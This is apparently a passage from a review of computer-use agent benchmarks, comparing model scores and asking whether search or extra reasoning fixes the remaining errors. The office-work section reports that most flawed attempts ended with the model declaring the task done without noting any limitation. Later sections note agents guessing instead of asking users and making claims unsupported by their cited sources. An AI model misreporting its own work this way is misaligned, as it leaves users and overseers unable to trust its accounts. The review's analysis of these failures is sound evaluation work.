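Newer models can quickly surpass what older models achieve with search. Tang and colleagues' tree-search agent completed 77.29% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld with GPT-5.2. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% on a revised version of the benchmark, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results. The model had one attempt per task and at most 100 steps. The best agent on the leaderboard, which was more than a model alone, reached 90.2%. The revision may have made some tasks easier to pass, so the gap between 77% and 86% is only approximate.

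### Office work from screenshots

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) describes a benchmark that the company built and then found too easy for the best models. The benchmark has 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent receives a short brief and some files, edits the files in the browser and saves them. A program then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

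The agent repeatedly looks at a screenshot, then clicks at a pair of coordinates or sends keystrokes. It has 17 tools, including one that runs several browser actions in a single call and one that ends the task. It gets no accessibility tree and no text from the document. Most tasks allow 120 turns, and every task has a two-hour limit.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. These scores are averages that include partial credit, so they aren't the share of tasks completed without a mistake. Two tasks that involve following a drawn line accounted for most of the lost points. On the other 50 tasks, all four models scored at least 99.5%.

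Artificial Analysis tried several ways to make the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. Five models, including the small Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Search could add at most two or three points on these tasks. The tasks also suit a step-by-step agent, because it already has the files and seldom needs to navigate an unfamiliar site.

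### Why trying again leaves many errors in place

The few remaining errors are hard for an agent to detect. Misreading the screen caused 48% to 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. The prompt instructed the model to finish once it believed the work was complete. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

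The errors also repeat. For four models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt. Random slips would look very different. Suppose an agent misses an item with probability q on each attempt, independently of the others. Over n attempts it makes nq errors on that item on average, and nqⁿ of them belong to cases where every attempt failed. The share of errors that repeat every time is therefore:

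nqⁿ / nq = qⁿ⁻¹

With q = 5%, this share is 5% for two attempts and 0.25% for three. The measured shares are many times higher, so particular items must repeatedly mislead the same model.

Artificial Analysis concludes that retries don't help much, but 46% to 71% of the losses in its figures were on items that at least one attempt got right. A program that could tell which attempt was correct could recover some of those points. The models' own reports are a poor guide, because most of the flawed attempts ended with a report of success.

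A value function has the same problem when it uses the model that made the mistake. If the model reads a 3 in a spreadsheet as an 8 and copies it into a report, it may make the same mistake when it scores the finished page, and give the page full marks. Averaging 20 judgments, as Koh and colleagues did, reduces random variation but doesn't remove an error the judgments share. A separate prompt for checking the work might still catch more errors than the agent's closing message does, but the test doesn't measure that.

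Giving the model another way to read the document worked better. Artificial Analysis ran the same tasks with code tools instead of a browser, which let the model read the values in a file directly. The top models scored two to three points higher, close to 100%. An attempt with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On a website without downloadable files, the closest equivalent might be zooming in on a table or reading the page's underlying text.

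### OSWorld 2.0: long workflows with changing instructions

Agents do much worse on long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 workflows that use 31 self-hosted websites and a range of desktop programs. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld.

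In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads a policy document, matches receipts in an email account against bank charges, and finds an employee's details in an old report. A new email can arrive while it works and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask a simulated user before submitting.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result. At its highest reasoning setting, it fully completed 20.6% of tasks, earned 54.8% of the available partial credit and cost about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 completed about 13%, and its score stayed about the same whether it could take 150, 300 or 500 steps. Among the models in the paper's breakdown by task length, none completed a task that takes a person longer than 163 minutes.

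Scores have risen quickly since then. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 has fully completed 44.33% of tasks, with 77.67% partial credit. The completion rate matches 43 of 97 tasks but no whole number out of 108, so the run may have left some tasks out. Steel.dev, which provides browsers for agents and keeps leaderboards, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% fully completed and 77.9% partial credit, with modified tasks and grading.

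Readers can easily mistake partial-credit scores for completion rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6%, which Steel.dev lists as partial credit on a subset of the tasks. An agent from Simular earned 73.0% partial credit but fully completed only 28.25% of the tasks. OpenAI has since released another generation, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as better at computer use.

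Several of the failures in *OSWorld 2.0* were failures to keep a plan up to date. In a purchasing task, messages in the team chat change the rules twice while the agent is working, the second time with a new budget and new vendor requirements. Agents often carried on with the old plan. When later evidence called an early decision into question, they often didn't revise everything that depended on that decision. Agents also failed because they forgot details read hundreds of steps earlier, guessed instead of asking the user, or submitted without checking the result.

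Replanning after every action, as in Plan-and-Act, is meant for this kind of situation, but it helps only if the agent has read the new message. Tree search has the same limit. It might try five ways to fill in the next field, and all five would follow the outdated rule unless one happened to open the chat.

Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of each model's activity in the analysis. This supports adding a critique step like the one in WebRollback more than it supports trying many branches.

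Branching would also be very slow on tasks of this length. Koh and colleagues' search replayed all earlier actions before each trial. Trying five actions at each of 300 steps this way would take 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 300), or about 226,000 browser actions. The test program in *OSWorld 2.0* pauses for three seconds after each action, so the pauses alone would take nearly eight days. Saving copies of the virtual machine would avoid the replays in a sandbox, but nobody can copy a live shop's server.

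### ClawBench: stopping before the last click

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 153 tasks, such as purchases, bookings and job applications, on 144 live platforms. A person first completes each task and identifies the network request that would make it final. When an agent sends that request, a program records its contents and blocks it to prevent real orders. A model then compares the agent's attempt with the person's.

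In ClawBench, all eight models ran inside the same browser agent, OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks, Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Every model failed the same 68 tasks. These models date from early 2026 or earlier, and the best score on OSWorld 2.0 has more than doubled since June, so the ClawBench scores probably understate what current models can do.

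Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 tool calls on failed attempts and 64 on successful ones, so lack of exploration doesn't explain its failures. Many of the extra calls were retries of pages that block automated visitors or repeated attempts to reach the final step. GPT-5.4, by contrast, averaged 13 calls per task and often quit early.

Six of the eight models also had many failures on the final confirmation page, where the agent had done the preparatory work but didn't submit. 机器之心's *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026), a Chinese press account of ClawBench, describes Sonnet 4.6 trying to buy a product from a cosmetics shop. The model found the product, put it in the cart and went to the checkout, but its attempt ended after 121 browser actions, partway through typing the street address.

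If a task ends in an irreversible action, such as placing an order, search would help only if it eventually took that action, and a cautious search may avoid doing so. WebOperator, for example, postpones irreversible actions while safe ones remain. Blocking the final request would let a search test a whole branch without placing an order, but Zhang and colleagues needed a person to identify that request for every task beforehand, and they excluded tasks with earlier irreversible steps.

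In the same press account, working one screen at a time was enough for Qwen 3.5 to fill in an insurance form of about 40 screens. When the site rejected a postcode and later a date, the model tried another entry and continued. The site showed these errors immediately, and the agent could correct them without returning to an earlier state.

### EverydayBench: finished work that people can use

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades an agent's finished work instead of its clicks. The 77 tasks include comparing products, planning trips and preparing research summaries with information from the live web. An agent can choose any sources and any result that meet the task's criteria. To pass, it needs an overall score of at least 85%, with no part of the work scoring below 3 out of 5.

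Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both running in Anthropic's command-line agent Claude Code, tied for first place at 54.55%. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each scored 49.35% in OpenAI's Codex. Across all 23 combinations of model and agent, 32.30% of attempts passed.

The agent program seems to matter here too. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.47% of the tasks in Codex, 22.08% in Goose, 20.78% in Pi and 12.99% in Qwen Code. The Codex run used a higher reasoning setting, so only the other three scores are directly comparable. Among those, the model passed seven more tasks in Goose than in Qwen Code.

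To find out why the best agents lose points, Huang and colleagues classified every part of the work that received less than full marks. Among four high-scoring configurations, 57 parts in every 100 lost something, usually a single point. The largest groups relevant to search were:

| Reason for losing points | Per 100 parts |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't consider an unstated need | 7.5 |
| It considered the need but didn't report what it found | 9.0 |
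| It didn't find all the required items | 3.5 |
| A claim went beyond the cited page, differed from it or wasn't there | 19.4 |
| The chosen items didn't meet the stated conditions | 4.1 |

The first row is the closest to a planning failure. In this task, a user wants to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it to short-term visitors. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property must be legally eligible but never checked whether local rules allow short-term rentals. A better plan would have made this check an early step.

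Exploring more pages could plausibly help with the first and third rows, which together account for about a fifth of the deductions. About a third come from claims that don't match their sources, which an agent can fix by rereading the page it cites, without comparing several routes.

### Comparing options in text

Current reasoning models can do some of the work of a search before they act, by generating a long text in which they compare several options, identify problems and revise their choice. A ReAct agent's thoughts served a similar purpose in a line or two.

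On the blanket shop's category page, for instance, a reasoning model might consider opening the first red blanket, note that nothing shows it is the cheapest, and decide to sort by price instead. It can do this without a click, whereas the small tree search in the same shop visited both pages before deciding. The model's approach is close to WebDreamer's, except that the model writes its proposals, predictions and scores in one text, and no program ensures that it considers every option.

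Such reasoning works when the current page and general knowledge about websites are enough to rank the options. Like voting, it adds no information from the site. Suppose one of ten posts on a classifieds site contains a particular picture, and the titles give no hint which. The model's first choice will be right one time in ten, however long it reasons. If it opens the posts one after another, it will find the picture after 5.5 visits on average.

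A capable model can also choose to open a page, read it and go back, as Operator did. It can compare the pages that remain in its history, but it has to keep track of untried options and undo any changes to the site on its own.

Many current models have a setting for how much they reason, and testing a model at different settings shows what extra reasoning can add. In the table below, the GPT-6 Sol results are from EverydayBench, run in Codex, and the Claude Opus 5 results are from the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard.

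| Reasoning setting | GPT-6 Sol, EverydayBench | Minutes per task | Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 28.57% | 3.6 | 33.01% |
| High | 38.96% | 4.6 | 36.89% |
| Extra high | 36.36% | 6.3 | 33.33% |
| Maximum | 45.45% | 8.9 | 44.33% |

GPT-6 Sol passed 29.87% of the tasks at the lowest setting. The maximum setting added 15.6 percentage points, or 12 tasks, for about five times the cost. Both models' scores dipped at the extra-high setting, but GPT-6 Sol's fell by only two tasks.

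The gains fit the idea that reasoning helps most when the information is already at hand. GPT-6 Sol went from two passes out of 11 to six on analysis tasks, and from five out of 16 to seven on tasks that mainly involve looking something up. These groups are tiny, though, and an agent that works four times as long may also visit more pages, so the test doesn't separate reasoning from browsing.

OSWorld 2.0, ClawBench and EverydayBench vary the model, the program or the reasoning setting, but none adds tree search or simulated lookahead to a fixed model. The findings from controlled comparisons with weaker models conflict. With GPT-5-mini, Tang and colleagues' tree search completed ten percentage points more OSWorld tasks than three independent attempts did. Simulated lookahead did not improve Qwen3-VL-Plus's performance on VisualWebArena. Neither result can be extended to Claude Opus 5.5 or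 GPT-6 Astra, whose remaining failures are of a different kind.
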